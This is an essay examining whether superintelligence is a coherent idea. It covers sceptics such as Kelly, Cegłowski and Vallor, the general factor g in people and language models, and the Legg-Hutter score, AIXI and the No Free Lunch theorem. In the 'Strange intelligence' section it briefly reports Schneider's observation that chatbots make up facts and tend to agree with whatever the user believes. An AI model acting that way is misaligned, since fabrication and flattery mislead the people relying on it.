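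Jules Verne was right that people would go to the Moon but wrong about how. In his story, an enormous gun fires the travellers into space, and the acceleration would have killed them. In 1920, a reader who believed Verne would have expected people to travel by gun, while a reader who dismissed him might also have dismissed Robert Goddard's proposal to reach the Moon by rocket. Both would have done better to check the physics, though they couldn't have learned from it whether anyone would ever pay for the trip.

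Self-replicating nanomachines have been in fiction for decades, but nobody has built one. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the engineer Eric Drexler proposed microscopic "assemblers" that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that they might multiply out of control and consume all life on Earth, and novelists used the idea. Drexler argued that such machines can exist because living cells are tiny machines that copy themselves. But a cell makes a limited range of molecules using chemistry that evolved over billions of years, while Drexler's assemblers were meant to make almost anything. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put single atoms in place. Drexler replied that his design didn't use fingers like that. They never settled the dispute, because neither could propose a test like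 Szilard and Zinn's afternoon experiment.

All three technologies appeared in popular stories, so an observer couldn't have used the stories to tell which would arrive. More useful questions were whether anyone could explain how the technology would work, which parts of the explanation were missing, and how to test them. Goddard's explanation needed no new physics. Szilard still had to find a suitable chemical element, but he knew what to look for. Drexler's explanation of assemblers lacked most of the chemistry. Three hand-picked cases can't show how often this method works, and assemblers may still arrive.

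Some sceptics about superintelligence do ask for an explanation. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, says he will worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. This is a fair demand, and it does not depend on *Jurassic Park* being fiction. But his evidence is out of date. He says that the best coding models struggle to produce much beyond basic demos, but AI now does far larger programming jobs.

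### Judging the idea by its believers

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski thinks we should also look at the people who hold the idea. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his site Idle Words, he gives eleven arguments against Bostrom's case and then turns to Bostrom's supporters. He imagines visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of conversation, you can't find anything wrong with their arguments. On the "inside view" you should therefore believe them, but on the "outside view" they are probably a cult, because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

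Cegłowski sees similar warning signs among people who worry about superintelligence. In his account, they multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, believe in a being with the powers of God, say there is no time to lose, and ask for money. He also says some of them have started to behave like the scheming machines they fear.

His best argument is that some people are very easy to persuade. He says he is one of them, and he cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who used to read crackpot histories and find each one completely convincing, even though they contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his own feeling of being convinced. It makes sense for someone like that to ignore a clever argument, even without being able to say what is wrong with it.

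The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The reply accepts that looking like a crank is evidence against someone, but argues that this should hardly matter once you have heard and judged their arguments. If one clown says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another says that 2 + 2 = 5, you can make fun of both, but you need arithmetic to find out which is wrong. Similarly, many people had wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost.

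This is a good answer for people who can judge the arguments, but it doesn't help the people Cegłowski has in mind, who can't. For them, MIRI lists ten respected AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, to show that the idea's supporters look respectable. But that is the outside view again, and its answer depends on which supporters you look at. Cegłowski doesn't always take the outside view himself. He begins his talk with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Their worry sounds at least as mad as the UFO, but he calls it legitimate, and he trusts their answer because they understood the physics.

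Much of Cegłowski's case is also about what the belief does to people. He asks, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" The belief could be true even if it makes people arrogant. Their arrogance is a better reason for keeping them away from power, which he also wants, than for doubting the belief.

The other side can also explain its opponents' views by their motives. Yampolskiy attributes scepticism about AI risk partly to researchers' careers and to the threat that a cleverer machine poses to people's self-worth. He also complains that the public listens to web developers, and cites Cegłowski's talk. If both men are right about their opponents' motives, neither side's confidence is much evidence for its view, and we have to go back to the arguments.

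Cegłowski proposes better science fiction as a remedy and recommends the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. MIRI replies with a passage from Lem's *The Investigation* (1959), in which a character predicts that an arms race will produce bigger and bigger electronic brains, until parliaments have to give them whatever they ask for.

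## Can one mind be smarter than another in every way?

One mind can be smarter than another in every way even if no single scale measures intelligence, because it only has to do better at each task. Sceptics are right that most minds can't be ranked this way, since each is better at some tasks and worse at others. But a superintelligence would by definition be better at almost everything.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. He objects that Bostrom and others draw intelligence as a line from a small animal to a genius, as if it were loudness in decibels. We can't say whether an octopus belongs above or below a parrot on such a line, or where a gorilla or a squirrel should go. A squirrel remembers for years where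 it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects AI to be similar, with each system far ahead of people in some dimensions and behind in others.

He then predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". This could be true, but it doesn't fit well with the charge of meaninglessness, because if we can understand the claim that no machine will do everything better than people, we can also understand the claim that one will.

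Kelly bases his prediction on engineering. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none of them as well as the proper tool, and he thinks a mind that does everything must make the same compromise. (The No Free Lunch theorem is a related mathematical result.) He adds that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. That is a fair warning, but a superintelligence would only have to beat people, not the best specialised machine at each task, and it could use the specialised machines too. Kelly himself grants that machines "as a class" outdo any individual's physical feats, and Genewein and colleagues would count millions of AI instances working together as one superintelligence. The hard part is getting a collection like that to work as one system that can decide which machine to use for each task.

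In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody dated 1 April, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) applied the charge of meaninglessness to size. They pretend to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Their argument is that nobody has said whether "human-level largeness" means height, volume, weight, or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", so any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. They admit that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

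The joke works because a cargo ship is bigger than a person whether we measure length, width, height or weight. But it doesn't show that intelligence is like size. Size has only a few common measures, which usually rise together, while intelligence may have thousands that may not rise together.

### Do mental abilities rise together?

In people, different mental abilities go together to some extent. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone who scores well in verbal reasoning, for example, will probably be above average with numbers. Spearman explained this by a single factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. To estimate it, psychologists look for the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer,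 2026), this combination typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. Researchers who built separate sets of tests, meant to measure different abilities, got estimates of *g* that correlated above 0.95.

So Kelly overstates his case about people. We can meaningfully say that one person is generally better at mental tests than another, and it hardly matters which large set of tests we use. But *g* leaves around half of the variation in scores unexplained, so two people with the same *g* can have very different strengths.

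Psychologists disagree about why *g* exists. One theory is that each person has a general ability, which helps with every task. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes another, that any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, so scores would correlate even without a general ability. A third is that having one ability helps a person develop others. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. The third theory fitted these results best.

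On any of these theories, *g* describes differences among people, who all have the same kind of brain, so it need not apply to machines. Similarly, people with long arms usually have long legs, but a crane has a very long arm and no legs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about IQ tests. Language models already score above the human average on them, but this doesn't show that the models can do whatever a person with the same score can do. In people, the score correlates with many abilities that the test doesn't measure.

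Researchers have found a strong general factor among AI systems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Krakauer found 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that this factor looks like a stand-in for the size of the model. Developers made their models bigger, and bigger models did better at everything. The factor may also have weakened. Krakauer put it at 92 per cent among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but at 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Four models are too few to establish a decline.

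These figures all compare machines with other machines, so they don't show where a machine stands relative to people. They do suggest that developers have improved many abilities at once, at least those that benchmarks measure.

### Three agents and five tasks

A small example shows how much follows from intelligence having many dimensions. Suppose a person, Maria, and two machines, Orion and Vega, do five tasks, each marked out of 100. Two examiners then work out overall marks. They weight the tasks differently, because the first cares most about technical work and the second about practical work.

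| Task | Maria | Orion | Vega | First examiner's weight | Second examiner's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 40 | 90 | 95 | 30% | 10% |
| Programming | 40 | 90 | 95 | 30% | 10% |
| Diagnosing illness | 60 | 70 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Negotiating | 80 | 40 | 85 | 10% | 30% |
| Cooking in a strange kitchen | 90 | 10 | 95 | 10% | 30% |
| First examiner's overall mark | 53 | 73 | 91 | | |
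| Second examiner's overall mark | 71 | 47 | 89 | | |

For example, the first examiner's mark for Maria is:

(0.3 × 40) + (0.3 × 40) + (0.2 × 60) + (0.1 × 80) + (0.1 × 90) = 53

The first examiner gives Orion 73 and Maria 53, while the second gives Orion 47 and Maria 71. Neither has made a mistake, and no fact about Maria or Orion could settle which of them is smarter overall. We could adopt a rule for the weights, as the Legg-Hutter score does by giving simpler tasks more weight, but people could still disagree about the rule.

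Both examiners put Vega first, and so would any other examiner who gave every task some weight. If the five weights are *w*₁ to *w*₅, Vega's lead over Maria is:

55*w*₁ + 55*w*₂ + 20*w*₃ + 5*w*₄ + 5*w*₅

Every term is positive, so the total is positive whatever the weights are. We only need to know who did better at each task, not their marks out of 100.

Kelly is therefore right that there is no single ranking of all minds, but wrong that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Whether Orion is smarter than humans has no definite answer, but Vega plainly is, at least on these five tasks.

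Bostrom's definition covers only "virtually all" domains, so Vega could have a weakness. Suppose it scores only 60 in the kitchen, 30 points behind Maria. If the other four tasks share the remaining weight equally, cooking would have to count for more than 53 per cent of the overall mark to put Maria ahead. But an examiner who cared only about cooking and negotiating, where Vega leads by just 5 points, could put Maria ahead by giving cooking a weight of 15 per cent. The words "greatly exceeds" in Bostrom's definition therefore matter too. If Vega led by 50 points at negotiating, this examiner would have to give cooking more than 60 per cent of the weight to put Maria ahead.

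The more dimensions there are, the harder it is to lead on all of them. If a coin toss decided who was better at each task, Vega would have a 1 in 32 chance of beating Maria at all five tasks, and about a one in a million chance of beating her at twenty. Real abilities aren't coin tosses, and anything that improves many of them together, as making models bigger seems to have done, makes winning at every task much more likely. Still, Kelly's argument is best read as a reason to think that superintelligence is unlikely rather than incoherent.

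### Strange intelligence

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Schneider (2024) rejects the common picture of AI progressing in a straight line from narrow systems through human-level AGI to superintelligence. She calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they are far better than people at some things and have serious deficits in others. They can draft ten pages in seconds, but they make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes. She thinks it would be absurd to wait for a machine that matches a normal human at everything, since a developer would have to make a chatbot worse at many things to build one. A savant system could become superintelligent by overcoming its deficits, without ever being human-level in this strict sense. She also thinks AI may never outpace us in every respect, and suggests reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality as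 possible exceptions.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with her about the straight line and call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is very different from ours. One of their examples is software that recognises objects in photographs. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person would notice, and the software will confidently give the wrong answer. Later experiments found that it was responding consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see, although critics had taken its mistakes as proof that it understood nothing. People also make ridiculous mistakes when looking at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

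If this is right, it is a mistake to ask when AI will reach human level. In the example above, a developer could turn Orion into Vega by steadily improving its negotiating and cooking, and the machine would never have the same abilities as Maria. It would be ahead of her at theorems, programming and diagnosis from the start, and would pass her at the other two tasks at different times. Graphs of exploding intelligence have the same problem because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a single quantity to put on the vertical axis.

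They also predict that savant systems are much more likely than a machine that outperforms us at virtually everything. As long as machines work differently from us, they argue, we will probably keep some strengths of our own. This is plausible, but their reason is weaker than it looks. A pocket calculator works nothing like a clerk with a pencil, yet it is better at every kind of sum. Machines that work differently from us are likely to have different weaknesses, but they may not be worse than us at anything, because a machine's weakest subject could still be better than our best. Developers also try to find and remove their systems' weaknesses. Whether they are succeeding depends on how uneven the abilities of real systems are, which we can't learn by analyzing the concept of superintelligence.

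### What "superhuman" leaves out

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a different objection, which is that even a machine that beat us at every task would not deserve to be called superhuman. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. Vallor replies that this definition treats a human being as nothing more than a versatile machine for completing tasks. She makes the same complaint about OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. She says a superhuman machine is easy to imagine once we reduce intelligence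 to what the market will pay for.

Vallor is right about the word "superhuman". It suggests something that has everything people have and more, while Bostrom's definition doesn't even require a superintelligence to be conscious. But her objection to what the label implies doesn't refute the concept. A machine that felt nothing could still design better medicines or weapons than any human expert. Garfinkel and colleagues mock a similar argument, that a machine could never *truly* be large because it couldn't be "larger than life". Vallor worries instead that people who call machines "superhuman" will come to value themselves less. It would be unfair to read her as making the argument they mock, since she doesn't claim that machines will fail at the tasks.

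Her objection also raises a problem for the definition. Bostrom's earlier definition lists "general wisdom and social skills" among the fields in which a superintelligence would excel, but only part of what we mean by these is a task. We could test whether a machine advises grieving people better than a good counsellor does. But when a widow forgives the driver who killed her husband, nobody else could do it better, because the forgiveness matters only if it comes from her. The same is true of keeping a promise, or of a friend's company. "Virtually all domains of interest" can sensibly mean only those in which we can compare results regardless of who produced them. These include most of science, engineering, business, war and politics, but not some of what people care about most.

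### The Google DeepMind yardstick

Genewein and colleagues propose a more exact standard. At a minimum, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must work about ten or more times faster. With 30,000 experts, it would have to do better in one year than they could in 300,000 person-years. For tasks where a group wouldn't help, such as writing a poem, the system can be compared with the best individual instead.

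The comparison specifies the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. If it allowed the latest technology, the standard would keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Experts with the technology of 2010 couldn't do that within ten years.

This answers much of the charge of incoherence, because it specifies which people the machine must beat, how long they have and what tools they can use. It also compares results on one problem at a time, so it needs no overall score. In the example, Vega beat only Maria, which falls far short of that standard.

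The definition leaves open exactly which tasks "virtually all" covers. The Google DeepMind researchers set such detailed questions aside, though they suggest that one could limit the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". Some tasks have to be excluded because people can already do them perfectly. Someone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly never loses, so no amount of intelligence would let a machine beat them. The definition should therefore require a machine to do better only where there is room to do better.

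It is less clear whether superintelligence includes skill at physical work. Bostrom's definition is about "cognitive performance", but Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that seeing in a cluttered room and grasping things with five fingers also take intelligence. Genewein and colleagues refer to all domains of human activity but leave forecasts about robots out of their study. A system that outperformed whole research fields but couldn't change a nappy might or might not qualify as superintelligent.

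The answer can also depend on how we count. If cooking is one domain out of a hundred, a machine that is bad at it can still be better than people in 99 per cent of domains, but if every dish is a separate task, the figure could be much lower. This raises the problem of weights again, because splitting a domain into many tasks gives it more weight. The choice hardly matters for a machine that fails at only a handful of things, but it could decide the answer for one like Orion, so reasonable people will disagree about borderline cases.

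Checking whether a machine meets the standard would be difficult, because nobody is going to hire 30,000 experts for ten years and deny them everything invented since 2010. The best substitute is probably to look at problems that large fields have worked on for a decade or more without success. If a system solves one of them within a year, that is good evidence that it meets the standard on that problem. Results are easier to check in mathematics, where people can verify a proof they could never have found, than in economic policy. We might have to wait years to see whether a machine's policy advice was better than the experts', and even then we wouldn't know what would have happened otherwise.

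Even claims about AGI, a much lower bar than superintelligence, are hard to assess when nobody says what the term means or how to measure it. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold. Scores on a single test can also depend heavily on the software used to run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the testers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

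It would be much easier to show that a system is not superintelligent than to show that it is. Passing a hundred tests wouldn't prove that it could pass the next hundred, especially if its intelligence is strange and it fails in ways nobody thought to test. But if ordinary experts kept beating it in a few important fields, such as medicine or diplomacy, it would not meet the definition.

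## Does mathematics allow a machine that is good at everything?

Mathematics allows a machine that outperforms people at everything they care about, but not one that outperforms every rival at every possible task. However clever an agent is, someone can invent a task that rewards a rival for behaving differently. Most mathematical arguments against superintelligence rule out only a machine that is best at every possible task, and Bostrom's definition doesn't require that.

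### The Legg-Hutter score

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence. It compares informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, sums them up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns this summary into a formula.

An agent chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses how many will come up heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. But if each coin comes up heads 80 per cent of the time, both do so 64 per cent of the time, and an intelligent agent will notice this after a while and start guessing two. Chess, an exam or a job could take the same form, with rewards for winning, for correct answers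 or for satisfied customers.

An agent's score is:

score = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

The symbol Σ means that we add up one term for each environment. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate, so there are infinitely many. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in a given environment. The total reward in any environment cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The program has to run on a particular computer, called the reference machine.

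The factor 2⁻ᴷ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. 58 would be wrong on an IQ test, and the Legg-Hutter score similarly favours agents that bet on the simpler pattern.

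Under these weights, Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one fairly complicated environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. It would score lower than a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing what our senses pick up. A machine could therefore outscore a person without being good at medicine or diplomacy.

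### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg devised the score. It works like this:

1. It considers every environment it might be in and gives each a starting probability based on 2⁻ᴷ.
2. After each observation it revises these probabilities with Bayes' theorem, so environments that predicted something else become less likely.
3. It goes through every way the future might unfold and works out how much reward to expect from each possible action.
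4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward and returns to step 2.

AIXI doesn't need a separate instruction to explore. It will try an unfamiliar action whenever it expects the information to pay off later.

AIXI isn't the best agent in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the 13th note an intelligent agent would have learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent agent that missed the pattern might say no and live. AIXI is optimal only in the sense that it has the highest average reward when simpler environments count for more.

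Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for a job, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may never finish running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Planning would be infeasible even if we knew K, because with 4 possible actions and 10 possible responses at each step, the next 20 steps could go in about 10³² different ways.

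Real machines might still get close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that ordinary programs can come as close to it as we like. Such a program could store a huge table of what AIXI would do at each early step, until the remaining rewards hardly count. The proof shows that the table exists, but not how to work out its entries. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms are guaranteed to approach AIXI as computing power increases, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small improvement.

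### No Free Lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the No Free Lunch theorem in 1997. It states that if every function is equally likely, no method of searching for the highest value of an unknown function does better on average than picking points at random. This seems to show that no agent can be cleverer than any other. A similar result holds for prediction, and we can check a small case by hand.

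There are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111. Suppose someone picks one, shows you the first two bits, and asks you to predict the third. If you see 01, the string is either 010 or 011, so whatever you predict will be right for one of them and wrong for the other. The same is true if you see 00, 10 or 11. Every prediction rule, however foolish it looks, therefore gets exactly four of the eight strings right.

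Now suppose that simple strings are more likely. Imagine a reference machine that has 2-bit programs for 000 and 111, 3-bit programs for 010 and 101, and 4-bit programs for the other four strings. (Real programs would be longer.) Each string in these three groups then has a probability of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 respectively, and the probabilities of all eight strings add up to 1.

| Rule for predicting the third bit | Strings it gets right | Score if all strings are equally likely | Score if simple strings are likelier |
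|---|---|---|---|
| Always say 0 | 000, 010, 100, 110 | 50% | 50% |
| Repeat the second bit | 000, 011, 100, 111 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Repeat the first bit | 000, 010, 101, 111 | 50% | 75% |
| Say the opposite of the first bit | 001, 011, 100, 110 | 50% | 25% |

For example, repeating the first bit now scores 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4, or 75 per cent. No rule does better, because this one picks the more likely string in every case.

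Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, while their score doesn't. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues similarly that intelligence only has to work in worlds with regularities. We evidently live in one. If every possible future were equally likely, a child who had burned her hand on a stove ten times would have no reason to expect a burn the eleventh time she touched it. The theorem also applies to people, so if it ruled out a machine that predicts better than a doctor, it would also rule out a doctor who predicts better than a coin toss.

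In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to search exactly when shuffling a function's values never changes how likely the function is. On a map of heights, a mountain would then be no likelier than the same heights scattered at random, so walking uphill would not help find the summit. The three authors also prove that favouring simple functions breaks this condition, at least when there are enough places to search.

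But Everitt and colleagues also found that the benefit for search is small. Suppose a prize is in one of a million boxes, and opening an empty box gives no clue about where it is. If every box is equally likely to hold the prize, any method will have to open about 500,000 boxes on average. Yet the problem is simple to describe, since about 20 bits are enough to give the number of the winning box. Even when simpler problems are assumed to be more likely, problems like this remain likely enough that the average number of boxes any method has to open grows in proportion to the total. Everitt and colleagues stress that the proportion may be tiny. Still, their result shows that no amount of intelligence helps with some problems that are simple to describe. For example, a superintelligence would be no better than anyone else at guessing a truly random password, though it might be better at persuading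 someone to reveal it.

### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue against the idea of AGI. They argue that people aren't general at all, and only think they are because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just less bad than others. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking and planning, and we mistake this for being good at everything.

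They say that a definition of AGI should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the popular definitions all fail this test. They call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because human abilities aren't general. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no finite machine could be strong in every computable environment. Their table lists OpenAI's definition twice, once as inconsistent, where it is credited to other researchers, and once as impossible to assess.

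The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general", which can mean broad rather than unlimited. A general practitioner, for example, treats a wide range of complaints but doesn't perform brain surgery. The charge of infeasibility rests on confusing a measure with a target. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, including very weak ones, even if no agent can reach the maximum.

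Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a machine with finite energy can't learn infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each would shrink towards zero. That would follow if the machine had to divide its energy equally. But it could use half on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on, leaving less than a thousandth of the total for everything after the tenth. Learning one task can also help with others, as learning to read helps with both law and medicine. They accept that this happens when tasks share a structure, but point out that training on conflicting tasks can make a system worse at each. The theorem doesn't establish how often tasks conflict, which has to be found out by experiment.

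Goldfeder and colleagues report that in December 2025 Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that an earlier version of the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in all computable environments. In their view, the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have far too little time and memory for this, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

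Both sides have a point, because one is talking about what a brain could do with unlimited resources and the other about what people can do in a lifetime. But Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a machine that beats people in virtually all domains of interest, and a machine can do that whether or not human intelligence is general. If anything, the chess example helps the case for superintelligence, because it shows that the best human performance in a field can be far below what is possible, even after centuries of practice.

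### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. They define it as an intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

This sounds much more like superintelligence than an alternative to it. In some ways it is more ambitious than Bostrom's definition, since it covers any task humans can do and his covers "virtually all" domains. It is less ambitious in that the machine only has to exceed people, not greatly exceed them, and is allowed time to learn. But that time makes little difference if the machine learns quickly, for example if it could learn to outperform surgeons in an afternoon.

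Goldfeder and colleagues depart from the usual picture of superintelligence by preferring many specialists to one generalist. Their slogan is that one AI should fold our proteins and a different one our laundry. They cite AlphaFold, which succeeded because it was designed and trained for one problem. One way to reconcile the slogan with the definition of superintelligence is to build a single learning system, copy it, and train each copy for a different job. If each copy lost its other skills as it specialised, no copy would be superintelligent alone, though the copies might be if they worked together as one system. They allow for arrangements of this kind, including models that send each question to a specialised part of themselves.

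Measuring the speed of learning departs less from Legg and Hutter's approach than its proponents suggest. They complain that the Legg-Hutter score emphasises ability over adaptability. But an agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and can lose reward while it finds out, so fast learners score higher. Legg and Hutter say explicitly that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that we should compare AIXI with a method of training models, not with a model that has finished training.

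A test of learning speed also needs a list of tasks to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues limit theirs to tasks with "utility", which they leave undefined. Someone who cares about drug discovery and someone who cares about looking after children could therefore test the same machine and reach different verdicts. By Goldfeder and colleagues' own standard, nobody can yet assess their goal either.

### The choice of reference machine

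The Legg-Hutter score has a deeper problem, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter knew this but expected it to matter little. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching computers lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. But an environment's weight halves with each bit added to its shortest program, so a difference of 10 bits changes the weight about a thousandfold.

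Changing the reference machine can turn the worst rule in the table into the best. Suppose a different machine has 2-bit programs for the three-bit strings 001 and 110, 3-bit programs for 011 and 100, and 4-bit programs for the rest. Repeating the first bit now scores 25 per cent, and saying the opposite of the first bit scores 75.

In prediction, experience eventually corrects a bad choice of reference machine. A weather forecaster with strange beliefs still sees whether it rains and can revise them. An agent that acts, however, may never get the evidence it needs. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that gives a very short program to a world in which an agent that departs from a certain routine never gets any reward again. As long as the agent keeps to the routine, this world looks exactly like an ordinary one. An AIXI built with that machine will therefore keep to the routine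 as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and it won't discover that departing from the routine is harmless.

Some versions of AIXI therefore come close to the lowest possible score on another reference machine. Any program, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some reference machine. Hutter, who co-invented the Legg-Hutter score, concludes with Leike that it is "entirely subjective".

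Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that could be used to exclude such machines. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs. Leike and Hutter reply that someone still has to choose the standard machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could simply agree on one.

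Agreeing on a reference machine would make scores comparable, as agreeing on the metre did for lengths. The scores still wouldn't be objective in the way that lengths are, because the choice of machine can make a program that does nothing outscore AIXI, whereas changing the unit of length never changes which of two people is taller. The choice could also have large practical effects. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on problems weighted by one machine and tested on problems weighted by another. The predictor's guarantees keep the same form but may become much weaker. With a 10-bit translator between the machines, an environment's two weights can differ by a factor of about a million.

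The weights are also open to a more basic objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The reply to the No Free Lunch theorem depends only on the weaker claim that some problems are more likely than others. But as the example of the three-bit strings shows, we have to know which problems are more likely before we can say which predictor is best.

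Another approach is to force the agent to explore. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also fall into a trap it can never leave and still satisfy the theorem, because from then on no agent in the same trap could do better.

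Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent can be at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents ever behave differently, we can write a program that rewards the first agent's behaviour and punishes the second's, and another that does the reverse. In the example of Maria and the two machines, Vega beat Maria at all five tasks. It could not have beaten her at a sixth task that gave a prize only for doing whatever Maria did next. But nobody needs that task done, so it doesn't affect whether Vega is better at the tasks people care about.

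### Generality and the mix of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system an AGI means nothing until we specify the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and how much time, data and computing power the system may use. He offers a simple proof that the mix of tasks matters. A system that is good at one task and bad at another can qualify as an AGI if only the first task comes up, but not if only the second does. The proof is correct, but few people would call a system general because it could do one task.

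He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI, but his proof requires a larger change. If the definition lets a system fail 5 per cent of the time, more than 5 per cent of the mix has to shift onto a task that the system fails. A system with serious blind spots is still vulnerable to such a shift, since users may start asking for exactly what it can't do.

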